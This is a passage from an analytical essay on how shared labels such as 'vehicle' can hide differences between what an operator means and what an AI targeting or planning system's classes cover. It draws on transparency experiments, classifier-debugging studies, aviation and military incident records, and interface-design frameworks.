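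The same kind of change to a display produced a gain of 14 points in one experiment, no effect in another and a loss in a third. Designers therefore can't assume that adding reasons to a plan preview will lead operators to reject more bad plans, even when the reasons expose the fault.

### Time and trust

Students in the 2024 experiment had up to 25 seconds per mission, and a mission without an answer counted as wrong. Their correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average, so most had time to spare on the missions they got right. The average excludes the missions they got wrong, and they may have run out of time on some of those. They may also have hurried to save effort, since they had 200 missions in a two-hour session. Shortage of time probably explains some of the accepted bad plans, but people who leave half their time unused seem to think they have checked enough.

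Few of these experiments varied time pressure directly. In 2017 Bhaskara listed its effect on the benefits of transparency as a question for future research. Some evidence suggests that checking explanations takes time. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, describes a 2014 experiment by Helldin in which software proposed how to classify targets. Showing the software's reasoning improved people's performance but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. The display with reasoning contained far more information than the others, and participants suggested that more training would have made them faster.

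The evidence on trust is stronger. For 67 of the 131 students, the software also showed a confidence rating with each recommendation. They learned in advance that "highly confident" meant a 90 per cent chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. They rejected 74 per cent of the bad plans rated "somewhat confident" but only 64 per cent of those rated "highly confident", even though Tatasciore and colleagues had put the same kinds of fault in both. This was a reasonable way to divide their effort, since only 5 in 50 "highly confident" recommendations were wrong, but it made them more likely to miss the rarer faults.

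The confidence ratings did not make people better at telling good plans from bad. When the software was less confident, they rejected more plans of both kinds. Mercado's notes on uncertainty may have worked better because they named things to think about, such as fog and speed, while a rating of the whole plan did not show people where to look.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots had an aid for dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence in each case were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But advice marked as low confidence was right only a quarter of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it, and some pilots said they did this.

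Neither kind of warning would help much in the village case. A detector with no class for motorcycles can assign full confidence to every car and truck it finds. If the preview reports high confidence on that basis, the students' behaviour suggests the commander will check less carefully.

Knowing a system's record has a similar effect. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. Greater transparency helped them reject bad advice when they knew that reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. The researchers suspected that people with a reliable aid did not look closely enough at the extra information. This is discouraging for plan previews, because a hidden mismatch can go unnoticed for months in a system with an excellent record. If motorcycles are rare, for example, most plans will be right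 whether or not the class includes them.

Letting operators choose how much detail they see does not appear to solve this problem. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues compared displays with a fixed level of detail to one that let people choose the level, and found that the choice did not make people more accurate. Offering more information helps only if people suspect they need it. Similarly, the survey respondents could ask what a word meant but seldom did.

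### What made the bad plans bad

The rates above depend on the kind of fault the researchers put into the plans. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information that the volunteer had, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence. Before each mission, the volunteer received four messages, such as patrol reports, vehicle updates or intelligence from the commander. Two of the four mattered for the decision. All the supporting information the agent displayed was accurate, so volunteers only had to notice what the agent's plan did not account for.

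The faults in the 2024 experiment were closer to ordinary mistakes. The software left out a condition shown on the operator's map or got the size of its effect wrong. For example, if it had left out rain on a vehicle's path, the map showed a rain symbol that was missing from the fuller display's graph. Operators could find the fault by comparing two parts of the screen, but they still accepted about 27 per cent of the bad plans. The researchers also put harmless errors into some of the good plans so that operators wouldn't reject a plan as soon as they saw any error.

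*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that a decision aid's advice can be wrong because of the context. This is realistic, because a commander will often have information that the software lacks.

The commander knows that people in the village ride motorcycles, just as Mercado's volunteers knew what the intelligence messages contained. To reject the plan, the commander must also realise that the software has left the motorcycles out. If an intelligence report mentions a minefield and the agent's reasons mention only speed and coverage, the omission is fairly easy to see, and the operators in these experiments were able to notice it. A shared label hides the mismatch. If the agent's reasons mention "all vehicles", a commander who counts motorcycles as vehicles will think the software has included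 them.

This suggests that people would catch a smaller share of hidden mismatches than the 55 to 81 per cent of bad plans they rejected in the two experiments. No experiment described here tested this, and none of those on recommended plans kept a label constant while changing which objects it covered. A suitable test would show two groups the same preview containing the word "vehicle", which would cover motorcycles for only one group. In the existing experiments, "fuel", "speed" and "rain" had the same meaning for the volunteers and the software, and the only mismatches were in the facts or the arithmetic.

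Helldin's experiment on target classification used software that sorted objects into classes, but it did not vary what those classes meant. Its three conditions varied how much the display showed about each decision. People received no support, a proposed classification, or a proposed classification with reasons.

These results therefore can't show how often shared labels mislead operators, or whether showing more reasoning would help or harm. It might help a good deal if the reasons happened to mention the paved roads, but it might do harm if three levels of detail about "vehicles" made the commander more confident that the word had only one meaning.

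The usual measurements are not well suited to showing what operators think the software has understood. A correct rejection shows only that someone turned down a bad plan. Bhaskara complains that the studies in her review did not test whether transparency gave operators a more accurate idea of how the agent works, though one of them did test what operators knew. In that study, Selkowitz and colleagues had volunteers watch a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They paused the simulation when the robot met an obstacle and asked about its status, reasoning and predicted outcomes. Volunteers who saw the predicted outcomes answered questions about the robot's reasoning better than those who saw its reasoning alone. The questions covered information that the fuller displays showed. Nobody asked what the robot would have classified as an obstacle, although pausing the task and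 asking would be a good way to find out whether operators know.

Barnes and colleagues also point out that the early experiments on the model were limited to separate, static decisions, with nothing carried over from one to the next. Real operators might learn the boundaries of a class over many missions, but they can't count on getting feedback after each one, as the students in the 2024 experiment did.

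### Finding faulty image classifiers

Research on image classifiers comes closer to the problem of labels, because the machine's output is a label. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Julius Adebayo and colleagues asked people to act as quality testers for a company planning to sell software that recognises dog breeds. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the breed the software predicted for each, and heat maps of the parts of the picture that most influenced the prediction. Some of the classifiers were sound, while others had deliberate faults, such as having learned to recognise a breed by the background it usually appeared against.

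The testers failed to identify the faulty classifiers from the heat maps. They relied mainly on the predicted labels and were willing to recommend a classifier if it seemed to identify the dogs correctly. Judging a classifier by its labels is sensible when the test pictures are representative of those it will be used on. It fails when the classifier gets the right answers for reasons that won't hold elsewhere, like the one that learned to identify wolves by the snow in the picture.

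This experiment did vary what a label covered in one respect, because sound and faulty classifiers applied the same breed names to different dogs. But the testers and the company agreed on what a beagle was, so both would count calling a beagle a poodle as an error. The testers also saw each label beside the dog's picture. A plan preview may show a shared label with no picture, so commanders who judged it as these testers did would have little chance of finding a mismatch.

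Adebayo and others followed this in 2022 with *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They found that explanations were ineffective when users did not know in advance which misleading feature a classifier had picked up, especially if the feature was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. This finding is more relevant to missing cues than to time or trust. A commander can check whether the class leaves out motorcycles, but has to think of that possibility first.

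*HIVE* (2022), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested how much people trust visual explanations of image classifiers' predictions. Nearly a thousand people took part, and they found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw explanations for four possible labels and had to choose the correct one, they succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The explanations carried some information about which label was right, but people tended to believe an explanation when they saw it alone. A plan preview, too, usually shows one interpretation of the order without alternatives.

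These experiments used image classifiers and explanation methods that are now old, and the explanations were pictures that many people find hard to read. A preview written in clear sentences by a language model could be easier to check. But in a newer experiment by Kim and others, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model, and they relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the response cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

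The effect of contradictions shows that people use a cue when the text contains one. But a preview with a hidden mismatch may contain no contradictions. If it uses "vehicles" for the same 40 objects throughout, the commander will find it consistent.

### A robot that displays the words it heard

When operators speak their orders, the software may also get the words wrong. Displaying a transcript is an obvious precaution. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, studied what happens when a robot displays a transcript during conversation. They found no earlier work on how such transcripts affect the way people interact with robots.

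The researchers used Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. When a person says "hello" and then stops talking for a fifth of a second, the tablet shows the word "hello" before the robot has replied. The researchers recorded 100 spontaneous encounters in the hall of a Paris science museum and another 108 in a laboratory there, where visitors wore eye-tracking glasses. They then analysed two short episodes in detail.

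In both episodes, the robot had misheard the person but still responded in a way that seemed to fit. The visitors accepted its words or gestures as appropriate until they read on the tablet what it had "heard". They then treated the same behaviour as a failure, and in one case even shaking hands with the robot came to look like a mistake.

Mishearing can go unnoticed between people in the same way. Rudaz and Licoppe note that someone in a noisy room may catch nothing of what another person says and still happen to give a suitable reply, such as returning a greeting, so neither notices a problem. The transcript revealed a comparable problem, so a cue that ordinary conversation lacks was enough to change people's judgement. Two episodes are too few to show how often this happens, or how many other visitors ignored the tablet.

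If the operator gave the village order by voice, a transcript that read "follow any vehicle leaving the villa" would reveal the mishearing before a drone took off. A correct transcript, like any verbatim repetition, would show that the system had heard the words correctly, but it could still have misunderstood them.

Eye tracking showed that visitors looked more and more at the robot's tablet, and less at its head and gestures, as the conversations went on. If operators reacted the same way, a flawless transcript beside a plan could draw their attention from the map, where a motorcycle without a symbol might have been visible. Rudaz and Licoppe did not test this with operators, but they warn designers that showing transcripts can have unintended effects on any conversational system.

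## Accident and incident records in which one label stood for two things

None of the experiments on recommended plans kept a label the same while changing what it stood for, but this seems to have happened by chance in a few accidents involving trained people using real equipment.

This section includes a case only if the records show that a person and a system used the same word, number or symbol for different things. Ordinary classification errors don't qualify. Each case needs evidence of what the label stood for in the system and what the person took it to mean. Evidence about the person is usually harder to get, because the people involved may have died or may have a reputation to protect.

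Three older cases meet the criterion, some more certainly than others. The labels in all three are numbers, so the cases closely resemble a hidden mismatch but are not examples of one. A track number refers to one aircraft or another, with no borderline cases like those of the word "vehicle".

### A descent of "33"

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 belonging to the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

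The autopilot could control a descent by angle or by rate, and the pilots used the same knob and small window for both. In the window, "-3.3" meant 3.3 degrees in angle mode, and "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute in rate mode, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*. The captain had briefed an approach at 3.3 degrees, which would have meant descending at about 800 feet a minute. Instead, the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later.

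The window worked like a small plan preview. It showed the pilots what the autopilot was about to do, using a number they had chosen.

The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes how a commission of investigation tried to determine which autopilot mode was active. The flight recorders had not stored the mode, so the investigators simulated the descent in both. The steepest angle the pilots could have set, 9.9 degrees, would have produced a descent of at most about 3,050 feet a minute. The autopilot had also begun to round off its entry into the descent at about 2,250 feet a minute, as the simulation predicted for the rate mode, rather than at about 1,965, as it predicted for the angle mode. These results leave little doubt that the autopilot was in the rate mode.

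The pilots may have thought the autopilot was in the angle mode when it was in the rate mode, because they had forgotten to switch it or had pressed an identical button nearby. Or the captain may have known it was in the rate mode and dialled "33" because he remembered that number from his briefing. The commission called both explanations "quite probable" and thought a fault in the control panel much less likely.

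A mistake about the mode clearly passes the test. A broken mode switch would also pass, since the pilots would still have read the number as an angle. The case is doubtful if the captain dialled a remembered number without thinking about its units, because he may not have attached any meaning to "33". The FAA's account at one point calls the mistaken selection "highly probable", which is stronger than the commission's verdict.

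The window showed the mode, but in letters a third the size of the digits, and pilots could read the letters only from directly in front. The commission wrote that once a pilot had confused the two values, the error was "almost undetectable merely by looking at the displayed value". Pilots were supposed to use their main flight display to check everything they selected. That display showed the mode but not the descent value they had chosen.

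Other instruments could have revealed the problem, because the aircraft was descending at four times the intended rate, with its nose low and its speed rising. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, apparently because of the speed, but did not ask why it was rising. The commission suspected he was almost totally confident that the autopilot was doing what he had asked. The students in the experiments also checked less carefully when they had reason to trust the software.

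The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the report's chapter on causes, lists other contributing factors. The crew had changed their approach late and then suddenly had much more to do. They hardly checked each other's actions, and the aircraft had no alarm to warn them that the ground was close.

Later versions of the display show the same rate as "-3300", which is hard to mistake for an angle. The change was sensible, but it doesn't confirm what happened in the cockpit. The commission explained that it wanted to give safety the benefit of the doubt, so some of its recommendations addressed points it could not prove.

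### Track 4474

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system gave each aircraft it followed a track number, and the crew used these numbers to refer to the aircraft on their screens.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) gives the US Navy history office's account. Captain William Rogers knew the airliner as track 4474, but the computer had matched it with a track from another US ship, the frigate Sides, and now listed it under the frigate's number, 4131. The computer had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. As the airliner approached, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots. The cruiser's own radar showed the airliner, now 4131, climbing.

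Cox's account fits the test better than any other case here, because it gives the question, the answer and both aircraft. Whoever looked up 4474 read the data correctly, so checking the same entry again would have given the same answer. If Rogers had asked where 4474 was, the answer would have been over the Gulf of Oman. The speed was a weaker clue. The airliner had been closing at 360 knots, but a fighter diving to attack might also have sped up.

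The number was only part of what went wrong. Before Rogers asked his question, an operator had already linked the airliner to a military identification signal, which probably came from an F-14 fighter on the ground. That was an ordinary misidentification and would not by itself qualify the incident for this section. A sailor had also missed the flight in a timetable, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones. Meanwhile, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner did not answer the cruiser's radio warnings. The reassignment of the number led to the report of "descending", which made an aircraft the crew already feared look as if it was attacking. Nobody can know whether Rogers would have held his fire without that report.

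The explanation also favours Rogers, because it means he acted on an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, in the Black Vault's online archive of government documents, includes the abstract of a thesis that compared archived data with an interview with Rogers. The thesis supported his argument about the track number and the other aircraft. Other studies focus on how stress affected the crew's decisions, and both explanations could be right.

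### Coordinates after a battery change

On 5 December 2001, a US B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb about 100 metres from American and Afghan opposition troops north of Kandahar. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, a US government summary of that day's briefing, gives an initial death toll of three American soldiers and five Afghan fighters.

An airman on the ground had radioed in the coordinates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, defence officials later concluded that he had sent his own position instead of the enemy's. He had changed the batteries in his GPS receiver and not re-entered the target, and the receiver automatically displayed its own location after a battery change. On this account, he mistook his own coordinates for the Taliban position.

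StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) includes a detail that may explain why he did not notice. He had first worked out the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets, then had to work it out again in decimal degrees for the Air Force. He changed the battery during this second calculation. A latitude of 31°36′ becomes 31.6° in decimal degrees, so he would have expected the digits to change. The troops' position would also have looked much like the target's, since a target one kilometre to the north differs in latitude by only about 0.009 degrees. Comparing the new coordinates with the troops' own position would have exposed the mistake.

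This is the weakest of the three cases because the explanation comes from officials whose full findings are not public, and the retellings differ. In Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, the restarted receiver transmits the aim point to the bomber. If that were right, nobody would have misread a number, and this would not be a case of one label standing for two things. It is more plausible that the airman read out the coordinates, since both of the other accounts describe him passing them on.

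### Two strikes in 2026

Neither of two recent strikes provides good evidence that a person and a system meant different things by the same label, although both look closer to the problem of plan previews because they involved categories of target instead of numbers.

On 6 July 2026, a drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Russian operators had reportedly launched about six drones towards a petrol station without picking out a particular object there, and had no radio link to control them after launch. The software on one drone then selected a target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building.

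The evidence about the drone is unusually good because its computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read which targets it had been trained to attack. However, Outlook India (2026) points out that the assessment comes only from the Ukrainian side and that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. A larger gap is that the published accounts don't describe what label the operators saw, if any, or what they thought it covered. People who send a drone to a petrol station may be content for it to attack the propane tanks. The deaths also followed from a miss, which could have happened with any definition of the target.

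If the account is right, the Zaporizhzhia strike shows that an armed force has sent out drones to attack a category of target instead of a chosen one. The category's limits then partly determine what a drone attacks, so an unnoticed difference between what the operator means by the category and what the drone's software includes in it could kill someone. The strike is not evidence that anyone misunderstood a label.

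The other strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible, but the US government denies responsibility.

Several news organisations have traced the strike to how the US military had recorded the building. The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* reports that two people told Reuters in March that officials appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. Bloomberg later spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials and found that the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab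 School Strike*. The school had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed a fence and a separate entrance by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An analyst noted changes in 2019 in a separate system, but the note never reached the main database.

These accounts agree on the main point, but they rely largely on anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. Some details are also inconsistent. According to one report, targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school, but images from 2018 reportedly showed a football field and brightly painted buildings.

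Even if the main account is correct, this was probably a factual error about the building rather than a hidden mismatch. The term "Guard facility" seems to have meant the same thing to the planners as it did in the database, but the entry was out of date. The village software made a similar error when it took a truck for a shed, though that label had never been right.

The case could count as one label with two meanings, because an old entry records that the site was a military facility when someone last checked, and a hurried planner might take it to mean that it still is. But Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that the targeting platform had alerts for records that needed rechecking, and that commanders set them aside to save time. If the school's record had such an alert, the system had displayed the difference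 between the two meanings.

A mismatch is more plausible in how staff used Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir. Some people at US Central Command reportedly expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. If they assumed the software had checked any entry without a warning, and it hadn't, then a clean entry meant something different to them than it did in the system. The published accounts don't describe the screens in enough detail to show whether this happened. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

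The distinction affects the remedy. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that some targeting experts hope software could automatically compare target records with public maps. Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab. It would not help a commander whose software had an accurate record of every "vehicle" but defined the word differently than the commander did.

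### What accident reports leave out

Investigators already know the outcome when they reconstruct an event. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission warned that its understanding, after exhaustive work, might differ substantially from what people understood at the time. It also kept some unlikely explanations in its report because they raised important safety questions, so an explanation is not necessarily probable just because the report includes it.

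Participants and later writers can revise the story too. Cox writes that David Carlson, captain of the Sides, judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner before the Vincennes fired. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he realized this only as the wreckage came down. The difference matters because a radio call from Carlson might have saved the airliner if he had identified it before the Vincennes fired.

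When an accident has several causes, investigators also can't determine how much the label contributed. Either a ground-proximity alarm or a less ambiguous window might alone have prevented the Air Inter crash. Investigators can reasonably recommend both, but they can't tell from one crash which would prevent more accidents.

It is hard to learn from accidents how common such mismatches are. Other pilots may have set "33" in the wrong mode and corrected it within seconds, but nobody has a count of those occasions. The French commission found that many documents with technical or operational information never reached the authorities that might have used them. Confidential reporting can fill part of the gap. A US scheme received 64 reports of ground-proximity alerts between January 1983 and April 1991, and in at least 35 of them the warning had prevented an accident. Those crews could report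 a near miss because an alarm had alerted them to it.

Testing before an aircraft enters service may miss the problem as well. For the A320's certification, four crews made 50 real flights and 20 simulated ones, and observers recorded 97 errors. The analysis found no misunderstanding of flight modes that it could blame on the new cockpit, although the surviving documents don't establish for certain which modes the crews used. Even if every flight had given them a fresh chance to confuse the modes, 70 flights would have been too few. If crews made the mistake once in every hundred flights, there would still be about an even chance of seeing none:

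0.99^70 ≈ 0.49

Accident records also over-represent mismatches that end in a crash or a death. If the drones over the village ignore a motorcycle, nothing crashes and nobody opens an investigation. These records contain no accident caused by a word such as "vehicle", but that is weak evidence that such mismatches are rare.

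## Display designs that hide or reveal the difference

Later versions of the A320's display made a rate of descent hard to mistake for an angle. A word such as "vehicle" is harder to fix. Designers could replace it with an unfamiliar term, but they have good reasons to use the commander's own words.

In his usability heuristics, which interface designers have relied on since the 1990s, Jakob Nielsen advises using the user's language instead of the system's internal jargon. Operators need less training to use familiar terms and can read them quickly when busy. A preview that read "Follow class 07" would take longer to check, and a tired operator might confuse class 07 with class 01. But Nielsen's advice also covers familiar concepts, so a display that uses "vehicle" for a class that excludes motorcycles follows the advice about words but not the advice about concepts.

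### Human words or new ones

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) make the fullest case for human words in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. They argue that if an AI system doesn't communicate in human symbols, people must either learn its internal representations or exchange raw material with it, such as images and video. They think the first would make for a poor future and expect the second to be exhausting. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of explaining, only by pointing at things, why you took an earlier flight than someone expected. It also states that explaining in words requires both sides to share a vocabulary to begin with.

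Kambhampati and colleagues propose a design in which the system can use any form of reasoning, and a separate layer translates between its internal model and the user's words. A classifier for each word detects when the concept is present. It should approximate the user's use of the word, so a perfect classifier would leave no hidden mismatch. The researchers expect real classifiers to be "noisy at best" and want the system either to allow for the noise or to resolve differences with the user.

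Kambhampati and colleagues consider labels from crowd workers sufficient for everyday words, because people generally agree on how to use them. That seems too optimistic for "vehicle", since VisDrone's own two lists differ over motorcycles, and people agree less about broad words than about words like "car". For specialised terms, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest collecting positive and negative examples from the person whose concept it is, which would suit the village order better.

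Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for new words because they think people and machines form different concepts, and that even the concepts they seem to share would differ on close inspection. They cite a single unit in a neural network that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name makes it easy to assume that the unit represents what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would add a small M, for "machine", to the word "sentiment" as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs in ways nobody has yet worked out. McDermott's codes served a similar purpose, but the marked word keeps a hint of the meaning.

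The paper's experiments show that newly trained words can control the length and variety of a language model's answers. They don't test whether a commander who reads "vehicle-M" would ask more questions than one who reads "vehicle", so that benefit is still a guess.

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that new words are unnecessary because a longer description can always replace them. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome, and that nobody would want to describe a house every time they mentioned one. For a plan preview, the objection is stronger than they allow. "Cars, trucks and buses" is only slightly longer than "vehicles", and nobody has to learn it. A new name becomes useful when a class is too irregular to describe briefly, like the survey definition of household furniture.

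They also consider the view that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models grow, and reply that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap. Neither trend would settle the village case, because even a very capable detector will leave out motorcycles if its developers configured it to.

The follow-up *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) shows how software might describe its own classes. The researchers add a new word to a language model, train only that word's numerical representation on examples of a concept, and then ask the model what the word means. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the model's description mentioned a lack of complete or coherent answers. The researchers check a description by measuring whether giving it to a model produces the intended behaviour.

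If the software describes its vehicle class in a sentence, developers could apply that check by giving the sentence to the detector and seeing whether it finds the same objects. But some of the descriptions in Hewitt and colleagues' study contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that had the right effect on the model but looked unrelated to a human reader. A description could therefore pass the check and still be useless to a commander.

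The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since both accept that a human word and a machine's concept can differ. Kambhampati and colleagues want to bring the classifier closer to the user's meaning, while Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want the label to show any remaining difference. A designer can do both by adding motorcycles to the class where possible and otherwise changing the label.

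### What each display would reveal

The table compares eight things that a preview could show beside or instead of the word "vehicles". Nobody appears to have tested any of them against a hidden mismatch in a plan preview, so the last column gives the nearest evidence. The entries on attention are rough judgements.

| Display | What it can reveal | Attention it takes | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
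| Label with a count | A difference in totals, if the commander has a separate count | Almost none | Invented examples only |
| Label with confidence | Likely classification errors | Little | Experiments with operators, none about class boundaries |
| Typical pictures | Gross misunderstandings | A few seconds | Experiments on people checking image classifiers |
| Boundary cases | Additions and omissions, if the right cases appear | A decision for each picture | Proposals only |
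| Objects left out beside objects included | Omissions | A lot, unless software shortens the list | Proposals only |
| Written inclusion rule | Exceptions that the rule names | Reading time | Survey interviews |
| Distinct name for the class | That the class may differ, but not how | Time to learn the name | Argument only |
| Questions about hypothetical situations | Differences over cases that have not yet come up | Several minutes | An exercise with army officers |

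A count is easy to add, so a designer may as well include it, but it can falsely reassure people because the items the system wrongly adds and those it omits partly cancel in the total. A breakdown by class is better. "31 cars, 6 trucks, 3 buses" fits on one line, and a commander might notice that motorcycles are missing. A detector with a fixed list of classes already has this information, and the display loses it only when a table of terms merges the three classes into "vehicles".

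Confidence scores estimate whether an object belongs in the class as the developers defined it, so they don't explain the definition. They can still help find boundary cases. If the threshold is 0.10 and a tractor scores 0.09, the tractor is just outside the class, and a display could show it next to an object that scored just above the threshold. Pictures of typical examples don't show where the boundary is, because they come from the middle of the class.

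Scores won't find every boundary case, though. A detector that has learned to ignore motorcycles may give them a vehicle score close to zero, which would put them far from the edge of the class even if the commander considers them an obvious borderline example. Developers would have to find such cases elsewhere, perhaps in the class lists of other collections, which include tricycles and tower cranes. Someone would have to study the class as closely as the survey interviewers had studied their definitions.

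Omissions are harder to display, because the software leaves out nearly everything, including goats, wells and washing lines. A useful display needs a way to shorten the list that doesn't depend on the vehicle class. For this order, it could select by movement, showing everything the cameras saw leaving the village in the past day and marking what the drones would have followed. An unmarked motorcycle would be easy to spot among a dozen pictures. But if nobody rode one out of the village that day, the preview wouldn't show the commander that the drones ignore motorcycles.

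A written rule has the best evidence behind it, because explaining official definitions greatly improved people's answers in the survey experiments. But in those surveys the official definition determined what counted, whereas a detector's written rule only describes what its developers intended, and the detector may have learned something else. Developers should therefore write the rule after testing the detector on pictures, and focus on where its label differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. "Cars, trucks and buses, including wrecks. No motorcycles or tractors" would be more useful to this commander than a definition of "vehicle".

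A distinct name such as "vehicle-M" prompts the operator to ask how it differs from "vehicle", but the operator needs one of the other displays to find out. The name may also lose its effect, since after a month an operator could easily start reading "vehicle-M" as "vehicle".

Answers to questions about hypothetical situations can also mislead. If a commander types "What will you do if someone leaves on a motorcycle?", a language model might reply that the drones will follow it, because that is a sensible answer. But if a separate detector classifies the objects and has no class for motorcycles, the answer is false. Such questions therefore have to reach the component that classifies the objects.

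### Repairing the difference

A display can reveal a mismatch without giving the commander a way to fix it. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, offer a framework for finding and repairing such mismatches. In their main example, a person asks an AI system to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The system produces bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text, which would also have fit the wording of the request.

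The paper calls this conceptual misalignment, a difference in how two collaborators interpret a concept that matters for the task. It calls each interpretation a frame. Two frames can differ in seven ways: which attributes count, what values they should have, how they depend on one another, what constraints apply, what to optimise, how much weight each element gets, and the broader way of looking at the task. These differences can stay hidden when both collaborators use the same words.

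The framework helps explain hidden mismatches, though it also covers more than these differences in which objects a word applies to. The commander's frame for "vehicle" might depend on whether a thing can carry someone out of the village, while the developers' frame might depend on its shape. The commander's frame would then include motorcycles and exclude wrecks, and the developers' could easily do the reverse.

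Collaborators repair a misalignment by making moves, which fall into three families:

- Situation-level moves change the information that the partner works from, for example by supplying an example or a counterexample.
- Process-level moves change how the partner reasons. One is a counterfactual, such as asking what would happen if the poster had to work in black and white.
- Frame-level moves edit the interpretation directly, by adding an attribute, say, or setting a constraint.

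For the village order, the commander could show the software a picture of a motorcycle, ask what it would do if a family left on a tractor, or add the rule that anything with an engine counts if it can leave. A game starts with evidence of a difference. One side makes a move, the other accepts, rejects or modifies it, and they check whether the difference is gone. They can stop once any remaining difference doesn't matter for the task. So the commander could ignore a difference over wrecks, because wrecks can't leave, but would have to deal with one over motorcycles.

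That starting point is a problem for plan previews because a route around a village can look right even when the class is wrong, whereas the poster looks wrong as soon as the person sees it. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that future software could start the game itself by stating how it interprets a word and asking whether the user meant that. They describe this as a demanding agenda that current systems only partly achieve.

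They also acknowledge that the frame on the screen is a working summary and may not match what happens inside the model. This may do little harm with posters, because the system can use the corrected summary to make the next version. It could be dangerous with drones, because a commander might add motorcycles to the summary and receive a confirmation while a separate detector kept ignoring them.

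The framework grew out of more than 200 hours of discussion between two of the authors and a reading of earlier research. The authors illustrate it by reinterpreting problems that other researchers had reported with three systems, which generated quizzes, merged visual sketches and helped people write essays. In the quiz example, the software was poor at picking out what mattered in a textbook passage. In the proposed game, it lists the features it uses to judge importance, such as how often a name appears, so that the teacher can remove the irrelevant ones. No teacher has tried this game. The authors acknowledge that conceptual misalignment may not have caused the original problems, so the framework is best read as a source of designs to test.

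Planning researchers call a more formal version of this idea model reconciliation. The best plan in the system's model of the task can look foolish to a user whose mental model of the system differs. To explain the plan, the system looks for changes to the user's model that would make it look sensible, rather than reciting its own reasoning. Suppose the commander expects a drone over the footpath because motorcycles use it, but the plan puts none there. Comparing the two models could reveal what the commander didn't know, that the vehicle class excludes motorcycles.

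To do this, the system needs a record of what the commander thinks "vehicle" includes. If both models contain only the symbol "vehicle", comparing them reveals no difference. Much of the early work used machine-readable models of simulated people, so it did not have to find out what a real person believes. Kambhampati and colleagues call for "vocabulary reconciliation", in which the system learns new concepts from the user, teaches the user its own, or corrects differences in what a shared word refers to.

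Blackbox, one of their group's projects, partly addresses this problem. A user asks why the system chose its plan over another, and the system answers with conditions or costs stated in the user's own concepts. Each concept has a classifier trained on positive and negative examples, and the explanation accounts for the classifiers' accuracy. If the system can't find an explanation, it can infer that its vocabulary lacks a concept. But if a word is in the vocabulary and covers the wrong objects, the system might still find a plausible explanation and so fail to detect the mismatch.

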